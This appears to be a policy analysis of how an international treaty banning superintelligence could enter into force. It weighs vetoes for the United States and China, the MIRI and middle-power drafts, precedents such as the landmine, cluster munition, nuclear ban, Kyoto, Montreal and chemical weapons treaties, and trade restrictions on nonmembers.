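To give China a veto as well, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 90%. The United States and China together have only 82%, so the treaty could not take effect until other countries with more than eight of the remaining 18 percentage points also ratified. A threshold can give both powers a veto and still let them start alone only if the American share plus twice the Chinese share exceeds 100%. The made-up shares meet that condition, and a threshold of 88% would work. The current figures add up to only 92%, so no threshold based on computing power would do both. Negotiators who want this result should instead name the two countries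 as required ratifiers.

Which states have a veto also depends on what the treaty counts. If it counted chips by owner rather than location, China could block the treaty only at thresholds of about 95% or higher, because Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips missing from the count could shift that threshold in the other direction. If the treaty instead measured production of leading AI chips, Taiwan would have a veto at almost any threshold, although China would object to Taiwan ratifying as a state.

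Drafters could freeze the shares at a fixed date so that nobody could gain influence by building data centers during the negotiations. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this, using consumption in 1986. In AI, frozen shares would soon be out of date, but using current shares would let a government dispute the count whenever the total came close to the threshold.

The formula assumes that all other states are willing to join. If states with a combined share h have refused, a state with share s can block any threshold above 1 − h − s. If the United States stays out, for example, China could block any threshold above 18%. A coalition that expects both leading powers to stay out therefore needs a very low threshold or a different measure. The middle-power draft uses GDP and population, and no single state is large enough to block its 20% rule.

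### What the AI drafts require

The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force, although some of its rules depend on the date the treaty takes effect. The first review conference would be held three years after that date. Scher and colleagues also count any further training of a model created before that date as post-training, which they would cap at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

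A long wait for ratification would give companies a reason to hurry. A company could train a model far above 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty took effect, and then argue that the model was existing AI, which the draft is meant to leave available. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect, but they could disagree about whether a large training run did so. A two-power treaty should therefore take effect quickly, or limit training from the day of signature.

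If a treaty doesn't specify when it takes effect, the Vienna Convention's default is that all the states that negotiated it must agree to be bound. That default would suit the United States and China well if they wrote the final text alone. If they invited 30 other governments to negotiate it, each of the 30 could block the treaty from taking effect. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an example and leave many details to negotiators, who would need to settle this one early.

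The draft treaty that Miotti and Wasil published in 2023 would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. No single government could block it, but two states such as Malta and Fiji could bring it into force without affecting anyone who builds frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, reports that the campaign group PauseAI gives priority to American and Chinese involvement, followed by the EU's. Diplomats could follow that order, but a treaty would still need a legal condition for taking effect.

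A two-power-first treaty should probably require ratification by only the United States and China before it takes effect. Neither is likely to stop development while the other continues, so each already has a veto in practice, and the requirement would give them little extra power. Requiring any other state to ratify would let its government delay the treaty or demand concessions. A coalition-first treaty should not require either power to ratify, since its purpose is to start without them.

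### Ways around a veto

Negotiators can include a strict condition and let willing states waive it. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, by default required every state in the region to ratify before it took effect. But any state could waive that requirement for itself when it ratified, and the treaty took effect in 1969 among the 11 states that had ratified with a waiver. Brazil and Chile ratified without one, so the treaty did not bind them until 1994. The test ban has no waiver option, so the states that have ratified it can hold conferences to encourage the others but can't bring it into force without them.

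In a superintelligence treaty, middle powers could use a waiver to start inspections and trade measures among themselves, while the United States and China could still insist on each other's ratification before accepting any limits. A waiver would not protect the early members from a race between those two, so they would need some other reason to use it.

Governments can also apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Provisional application can last for decades, as it did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

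But a state can usually end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join. The MIRI draft's 12-month notice requirement would not bind it unless the negotiators had agreed to apply that rule provisionally too. Domestic law is another obstacle. An American president could probably exchange information about chips under existing powers, but would probably need congressional authorization to ban private companies from large training runs. Provisional application is therefore better suited to building a monitoring system than to enforcing a long halt.

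A framework convention would separate those two tasks. Its members first agree on general duties and institutions, then add specific limits in later protocols, each with its own condition for entry into force. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favor this approach for AI and would list the planned protocols in advance, with timelines for negotiating them. A small number of ratifications could be enough to bring the convention into force and establish its inspectors, while the protocol capping training would take effect only after the United States and China had ratified it.

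A single treaty can do something similar if some obligations start only once a rival has ratified. France, the Soviet Union and Britain used this method with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Each accepted the ban only toward other states that had joined. A cap on AI training can't apply toward some countries and not others, because a company either trains a large model or doesn't. The treaty would have to suspend the whole cap for the United States until China ratified, and for China until the United States ratified.

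Both powers would meanwhile declare their chips and admit inspectors. Neither would lose its lead by ratifying first, and engineers could start work on secure monitoring devices, which may take two to five years. Each might still wait for the other to accept inspectors, because the first to do so would reveal more about its data centers. Negotiators could reduce that risk by having both countries open the same number of sites on the same day. They could also delay the cap until inspectors confirmed that large training runs had stopped in both countries, since a government can ratify a ban and then break it.

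## How did treaties fare when major powers stayed out?

Middle powers that banned superintelligence without the United States or China would have several precedents. Since 1997, governments have adopted treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases that the United States never ratified. Russia and China also stayed out of the three weapons treaties, and China joined the climate treaty without a limit on its emissions. Most members of all four treaties complied, but a treaty can change its members' behavior without achieving its aim.

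### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bars members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years of joining and clear mined land within ten. The countries that never joined include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Greece and Ukraine still held mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively. Clearing land has taken much longer. Thirty-one members have finished, according to the Monitor's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), but most of those with land left to clear have been working for 20 years or more.

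The use of mines fell as well. The Monitor, a research project run by campaigners against these weapons, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Open trade in mines between governments almost stopped. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but in 2025 the Monitor listed only 12 producers, none of them treaty members. It thought that just four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) were actively making or developing mines.

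For many years the United States behaved almost like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. It made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in paying for clearance (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also exported none from 1992 until 2024. The treaty can't explain all of this, since the export halt began five years before the treaty existed. But the international campaign that produced the treaty was already under way by 1992, and American restraint lasted long after the United States declined to join.

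That restraint depended on who was president. Barack Obama barred the use of mines outside Korea, and Donald Trump dropped that limit in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits again and let regional commanders decide when to use mines.

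The new interim policy from the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, still rules out mines that stay dangerous indefinitely and requires any mine the United States uses to destroy itself within 30 days. This goes somewhat beyond a weaker agreement on mines that the United States did join, so American policy is well short of a return to the 1980s. However, the treaty also bans self-destructing mines, and each president was able to change the policy without notifying or consulting the treaty's members.

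Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. Five members that border Russia have left the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. They had to give only six months' notice. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

Ukraine could not leave, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't allow. The other members rejected the suspension but had no way to enforce this, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Ukraine has been using mines. The members expressed "regret" about the five departures. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

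The Mine Ban Treaty has lost few members. It has 162 with Lebanon's recent accession, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a report by the mine-clearing charity MAG. But mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Just over half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then act like landmines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons much as the Mine Ban Treaty bans mines. It had 111 members in 2025, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). The United States, Russia and China stayed out, as did Israel, India and Ukraine.

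By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million munitions. The convention may also have affected companies in countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions because the political climate made it hard to get export approval. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had also stopped.

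Neither halt looks permanent. Mines Action Canada, summarizing the Monitor's 2026 report, says Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. The report also found signs that the United States intends to make them itself again. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) says the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

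Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and neither belongs to the treaty banning them. The United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, almost 240% more than in 2024, according to MAG (2026). DanChurchAid's *New report* (2026) puts 927 of those casualties in Ukraine.

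On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the convention. James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024) reports that Lithuania had never made or used cluster munitions but said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed its security needs. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. No other member has followed so far, although most of Lithuania's neighbors had never joined. Human Rights Watch (2025) named eight European countries outside the convention that could now resort to cluster munitions, but found little evidence that any of them had significant stocks.

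Nonmembers' conduct has affected cleanup less than any other part of the convention. Clearance teams made more contaminated land safe in 2025 than in any earlier year. But members relied on money from the United States, a nonmember. When it froze its foreign aid in February 2025, clearance stopped or slowed in several regions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

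### Nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. It took effect in January 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or begun to join, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). About three-quarters of them had completed the process.

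None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, nor has any country that relies on American nuclear protection, such as the NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The members therefore gave up very little, since nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty began their first review conference in New York on November 30, 2026. Guterres urged more countries to ratify at the opening, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund for it. They also issued a joint declaration, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty's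 members had failed to do in May. Governments agree on disarmament more easily when the countries that would have to disarm are not taking part.

Supporters of the ban never expected the nuclear powers to join soon. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons hoped that a legal ban would stigmatize the weapons, as earlier bans had done with mines and cluster munitions, and that investors, voters and allied governments would then pressure the countries that had them. Six months after the vote, ABP, a Dutch pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, decided to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. Other financial institutions have made similar decisions.

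The nuclear powers deny that the stigma matters. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join, and argued that the ban ignored the threats that made deterrence necessary. Other critics add that public pressure works only on democracies, so a successful campaign would disarm Britain and France before it affected Russia, China or North Korea.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty can take some encouragement from public opinion. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) showed Americans their government's arguments against the ban. This reduced support for the ban, but majorities still favored nuclear disarmament. However, public opinion may not change what a government does if people don't vote on the issue. Selling shares in nuclear weapons makers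 also matters less than it would in most industries, because governments buy all the nuclear weapons and can keep paying whoever makes them.

So far, the behavior of governments favors the critics. All nine nuclear powers are modernizing their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Several NATO members, including Germany and Norway, sent observers to the ban's first meeting in 2022, but Democracy Now! lists the NATO countries among those absent in 2026. Stigma could take decades to work, so it is still early to judge, but the governments closest to joining have moved further from doing so since Russia invaded Ukraine.

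### The Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, joined without any limit on their emissions. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against accepting a treaty on those terms. President Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

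The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly kept it from taking effect. The treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized ones that together had produced at least 55% of the industrialized world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

| | Share of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
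| All others | 44.4% |

If every other country had been willing to join, Russia could have blocked the treaty only if the threshold for taking effect had been above 82.6%. Once the United States and Australia had refused, Russia could block it at any threshold above 44.4%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia.

Russia used this position to win concessions. In November 2001 other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union accepted Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Russia didn't have to cut emissions to meet its target, which was its 1990 level, because its emissions had fallen by about a third when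 the Soviet economy collapsed.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were almost a fifth above it. That December, Canada announced it was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mainly to buy emission credits from other countries. The protocol's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving or by refusing to accept a target for that period. Japan and Russia accepted no target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that set the limits for that period did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

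All 36 countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets for the whole first period met them, although nine needed credits from abroad, according to an assessment by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016). But much of the total reduction came from Eastern Europe's economic collapse, which happened before the protocol existed. To measure Kyoto's effect, economists therefore have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it.

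In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) also examined whether emissions had moved to other countries. If a German company closes a steel mill and Germany imports the same amount of steel from China, Germany's emissions fall but the world's don't. They calculated each country's carbon footprint by taking its domestic emissions, adding those from making its imports, and subtracting those from making its exports. Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, they compared how footprints changed in countries that had accepted binding limits and in those that had not.

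The comparison would be misleading if the countries that accepted limits were already planning to cut emissions. To reduce that problem, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership in the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Governments that like international agreements tend to join both the court and Kyoto, but joining the court should not directly affect carbon emissions.

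"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" found that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's own emissions by about 7%. Its carbon footprint did not fall, because the ratio of its imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The paper concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on global emissions. It could have raised them if production moved to countries with dirtier power plants.

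That conclusion is probably too strong. The data end in 2007, just before the binding period began. China also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, around the time that many countries ratified Kyoto, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Governments that support an international court may also care more about the climate, in which case using court membership to isolate Kyoto's effect doesn't work.

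Later studies disagree about both halves of the result. Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, compared each country with a composite of countries without targets and also found a reduction of about 7%. But Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017), who used a similar method on the largest emitters with targets, found very little evidence of one. On imports, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no sign that the European Union's carbon market, its main tool for meeting its target, had moved manufacturing abroad. Companies received most of their permits free, so they had little reason to leave.

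Kyoto probably reduced members' emissions a little, though part of that reduction was probably emissions moving to other countries. Both effects were small compared with the growth in emissions in countries without limits. China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2012 were more than 50% above their 1990 level. US emissions were slightly above their 1990 level, although more than a thousand American mayors had promised to meet the Kyoto target in their cities.

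### Which aims can survive a nonmember?

| Treaty | What members could do by themselves | What depended on nonmembers |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions | Destroy their own stocks and clear their own land | Whether armies elsewhere kept using the weapons |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Stay free of nuclear weapons and help victims of testing | Whether any nuclear weapons remained |
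| Kyoto Protocol | Reduce their own emissions | Whether emissions grew elsewhere |
| A superintelligence ban | Stop development on their own territory | Whether anyone built superintelligence |

The two humanitarian treaties can best achieve their aim without the major powers, because they aim to prevent injuries and each mine a member destroys can no longer injure anyone. Russia's mines in Ukraine don't undo the clearance of a minefield in Mozambique. Kyoto can achieve its aim only in part, since a nonmember can produce what members stop producing. Abolishing nuclear weapons is impossible while even one nuclear power refuses, although the world is still safer with nine such powers than it would be with thirty.

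A superintelligence ban would gain less from partial success than earlier treaties have. The Mine Ban Treaty has prevented many injuries even with 12 mine producers outside it, but a single superintelligence builder outside an AI treaty could make the members' compliance worthless.

Members' restraint could also help a nonmember. If Britain and Canada banned frontier research, some of their researchers would probably move to California, much as Aichele and Felbermayr think some carbon-intensive production moved to countries without emissions limits. A ban might still slow the whole field if enough researchers switched to other work instead.

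The withdrawals from the mine and cluster munition treaties suggest that members of an AI coalition would be most tempted to leave when the United States or China seemed close to superintelligence, which is when the treaty would matter most. The Baltic states and their neighbors left while neighboring Russia, a nonmember, was using the weapons in a war. Finland can start making its own mines fairly quickly, but a middle power could not catch up with American AI in a few months, so it would be more likely to leave to ask Washington for protection or access to its AI.

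### Can norms change great powers first?

Advocates of treaties without great powers reply that membership is the wrong measure. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower argues that a treaty can create expectations about proper behavior that affect even states that oppose it. Bower found that several nonmembers of the Mine Ban Treaty had adopted parts of the ban and accepted complete prohibition as a future goal. France similarly promised to follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty long before it joined.

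The US record on mines and cluster munitions supports this argument up to 2022. A superintelligence norm might work similarly. AI companies need investors, customers and especially researchers, and many of their employees already worry about the speed of development. If most governments had declared superintelligence illegal, companies would find it harder to recruit people to build it, and a president who wanted to restrain the industry could point to a standard that other countries had accepted.

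Some nonmembers followed the norms against mines and cluster munitions, but they were giving up weapons they thought they could do without. Many went back to these weapons once they thought they needed them. The United States has called winning the AI race vital, so it seems to view superintelligence more as it views nuclear weapons today than as its generals viewed landmines in 2010. Nonmembers can also adopt part of a norm to avoid the rest. Some avoided the full ban on mines by accepting weaker rules instead, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's book. In AI, countries could use the principle of human control in the same way, accepting it in place of a full ban.

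A norm against superintelligence would also have to prevent every attempt to build it, whereas the American use of mines in Afghanistan in 2002 did little damage to the mine ban. Perhaps the best example of a norm that has held without exceptions is the one against using nuclear weapons, which no country has done since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo that developed among governments and the public well before any treaty banned the weapons. But fear of retaliation also helped, and because the taboo covers only use, it never stopped any country from building the weapons.

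None of the four treaties penalized countries for staying out. They set no tariffs on nonmembers' goods and cut off no supplies, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer cut nonmembers off from the chemicals it controlled. The four treaties' failure to bring in the great powers is strong evidence against relying on example alone, but much weaker evidence about the middle-power draft, whose members would restrict trade with any country that refused to join.

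## Can trade restrictions persuade outsiders to join?

Two treaties that restrict trade with nonmembers, one on the ozone layer and one on chemical weapons, now include almost every country. Trade restrictions can persuade a state to join a treaty if staying out would hurt it more than joining. Most countries would probably be in that position if the United States and China led a superintelligence treaty, but a leading power that expected to win the AI race might not be.

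### When joining pays

No world government can make states keep their promises, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to join and stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties can often do little, because a state benefits from other countries' restraint whether it joins or not.

A state's decision therefore depends on what its own membership changes. Let c be the cost of complying, b the benefit it gets from its own restraint, and T(n) the trade it loses by staying out when n other states are members. It joins when

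T(n) ≥ c − b.

Suppose complying costs a state 10, its own restraint brings it a benefit of 2, and each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 1. Joining then has a net cost of 8, so a state joins once eight others have. If all states are alike, the treaty will end up with either every state or none, because members would leave a group of seven. Negotiators can avoid this problem by having the treaty take effect only after nine ratifications, so that each member starts with eight others and no state bears any cost before then.

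This example assumes that members lose nothing by restricting trade. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), outsiders can retaliate, so a state that joins loses trade with every state still outside. The table shows results from their model, using the same numbers, for a world of 21 identical states.

| Other states that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining, no retaliation | Cost of joining, with retaliation |
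|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Retaliation raises the tipping point from 8 to 14 other members. In this model, it is always more than half of the other countries, however small the burden of compliance.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. Each player earned more by not contributing to a common good, but the whole group did better if everyone contributed. The groups could vote to link contributions to trade, so that contributors and noncontributors put tariffs on each other. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. The other rule worked like a treaty: the link needed enough votes to reach the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

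When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups with the single-vote rule tried the trade link, but fewer than half succeeded. Three-quarters of the groups with the treaty rule tried it, and those groups succeeded. When trade was worth more, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the link under the single-vote rule did well, as did almost all of the 19 that tried it under the treaty rule. Student games are weak evidence about governments, but these results support requiring a minimum number of members before any penalties begin.

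### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first limited and later banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It was to take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it by then, and enough did. No specific state had to ratify, so a country could block the treaty only as part of a group that accounted for more than a third of consumption.

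UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's trade clause, required members to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers within a year. Starting in 1993, developing-country members could not export CFCs to nonmembers, and a 1990 amendment extended that ban to all members. The clause also called for a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, that members would stop buying from nonmembers. Negotiators considered also banning goods made with CFCs that didn't contain them, such as some electronics, but experts found this was not feasible.

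These bans were credible because they also protected the members. If members had stopped making CFCs but kept importing them, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that members' wish to prevent this made the threat credible, and that they never had to carry it out. The second claim seems too strong, since the import ban applied from January 1990, when China, India and many others had not yet joined. Still, the ban did not lead to a long trade war.

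The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India had resisted at first because it planned to make and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, but each new member shrank the market open to outsiders. The last few countries joined by 2009.

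Developing countries also had more time to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their compliance costs. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China and India joined after both the import ban and the fund had begun, so the dates don't show which persuaded them. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thinks the payments also helped make the trade threat fair. Some countries damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it, and forcing them to cut back without compensating them might be unfair.

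Economists disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Some argued in the 1990s that countries had only promised cuts they would have made anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Barrett and Dannenberg cite work by Wagner (2015) showing that early ratifications caused others to ratify, which is what the theory predicts if trade restrictions matter.

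The problem was also unusually easy to solve. CFCs had affordable substitutes, which the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states had reason to act even if no one else did. In Barrett's rule, b was larger than c for those states, so they didn't need the threat of trade restrictions to join.

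I think the argument over trade, substitutes and money is partly misguided, because they work together. In the example above, a fund that paid half the cost of complying would lower the tipping point from eight other members to three, and cheap substitutes would do the same. The trade ban would then be needed only for the states that still found joining slightly costly, so it wouldn't have to be very harsh.

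### Chemical weapons and climate clubs

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with nonmembers in steps. Since 1997, it has barred members from sending them the most dangerous chemicals it lists. In 2000, a ban also took effect on trading chemicals from a second list, which includes some with industrial uses. Members may still sell common industrial chemicals on a third list to a nonmember if its government certifies that the use is peaceful.

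The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. But the restrictions did not persuade some of the states that most wanted the weapons. Syria stayed out for 16 years and joined in 2013 only when the United States threatened airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined.

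In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a blunter penalty for staying out of a climate agreement. Members of his "climate club" would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He modeled 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in every region, and at $50 it took about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not hold a large club together.

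The same tariff therefore fails once membership requires a large enough sacrifice. A US government that considers AI vital would see a halt to frontier AI as a far greater sacrifice than a $100 carbon price. Nordhaus also assumed that nonmembers would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that this promise isn't credible, because a country that faces tariffs does better by imposing its own.

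### What outsiders would lose under the AI drafts

The Montreal Protocol left nonmembers free to make CFCs and sell them to each other. The MIRI draft would go further. Under its first article, only members could own or operate AI chips or chip factories that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have members deny nonmembers these chips and factories. Members would also agree to help stop nonmembers from developing superintelligence, or at least not to obstruct such efforts.

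The AI chip supply chain makes trade restrictions more practical than they sound. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) notes that each of the goods nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so MIRI expects a nonmember's stock to lose value over time. The nonmember's trade loss in Barrett's rule would then grow even if no more states joined.

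The middle-power draft adds import limits on nonmembers' AI services, and MIRI has since suggested import bans too. These measures would restrict the use of AI as well as its development, just as the Montreal Protocol limited the use of CFCs as well as their production. Without them, a country could stop its own companies from training large models and then buy the results from a foreign company without such limits. MIRI also worries that these foreign companies would undercut members' firms, which would then lobby against the treaty.

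Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to the coalition's data centers for socially useful AI, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid by richer ones. The founders would do most of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. This would matter to small countries, which may have no intelligence services able to look for hidden data centers.

For a country like Chile or Kenya, a treaty that included both leading powers would resemble the Montreal Protocol. Complying would require little because the country has no frontier developer to shut down, and staying out would cut it off from almost every supplier of advanced chips. A coalition without either power could threaten much less. The middle-power draft's 20% rule would start penalties well below the tipping point in Barrett and Dannenberg's model with retaliation. Real countries, unlike those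 in the model, are not identical, and a coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would have more power than its size suggests. But its members could still be harmed by restrictions that persuaded nobody else to join.

### Would trade law allow it?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids its members from banning imports or exports, or treating one member worse than another. Barrett thought in 2000 that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions probably broke the rule against discrimination, but no country had complained.

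Trade restrictions under a superintelligence treaty would probably rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a state take action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as when goods supply armed forces or during an "emergency in international relations." The General Agreement on Trade in Services has a similar clause. Restrictions on advanced chips would fit fairly easily because armies use them. A ban on a foreign chatbot for accountants would be harder to defend unless the danger of superintelligence itself counted as an emergency.

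WTO panels have held since 2019 that they may check whether such an emergency exists, and in 2022 one rejected the American use of the security exception to justify steel tariffs. The United States maintains that each country may judge its own security interests. This would make it awkward for the United States to challenge a coalition's restrictions, particularly as it restricts chip exports to China on security grounds. A ruling might not settle much, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 and the losing side can block a decision by appealing it.

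The exception also covers measures that states take under the UN Charter to keep the peace. A Security Council resolution would therefore give the restrictions a much firmer legal basis. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so a coalition that lacked either country would be the least likely to get this protection, even though it would need it most.

### Where the comparison breaks down

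Some people in Washington and Beijing may think that building superintelligence while others hold back would let their country dominate the world, whereas no country thought this about making CFCs. Suppose a leading power in the 21-state example sees a 10% chance that racing will bring it a gain worth 300. Giving up that chance is an expected loss of 30, which raises its net loss from joining from 8 to 38. Even if all 20 other states joined, they could impose a loss of only 20, so they would have to nearly double their penalties to change its mind.

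Fear of superintelligence would affect a state's decision through b, the benefit of its own restraint. With CFCs, that benefit didn't depend much on who else had joined. With superintelligence, it is small while a rival keeps building and largest for the last state still building, because that state alone decides whether superintelligence gets built. If the last holdout feared extinction, it would have a strong reason to stop, and a trade penalty could be unnecessary. If it instead expected to control superintelligence, it would have the most to gain from continuing, since it would have no competitors left, and the same penalty could be useless.

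Members could also become less willing to keep the restrictions. A country that gave up American AI would have nothing as good to replace it, whereas CFCs had substitutes that did the same job. The gap would widen each year that American companies kept improving their models. Export bans would also hurt some of the members' largest companies. Barrett finds that, in general, harsher punishments are less credible because they do more harm to the countries imposing them, and here that harm would grow over time.

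Trade threats can change even US policy when the stakes are modest. After the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the European Union won a WTO case and prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European tariffs began. But he was giving up protection for only one industry, and WTO rules allowed the European response.

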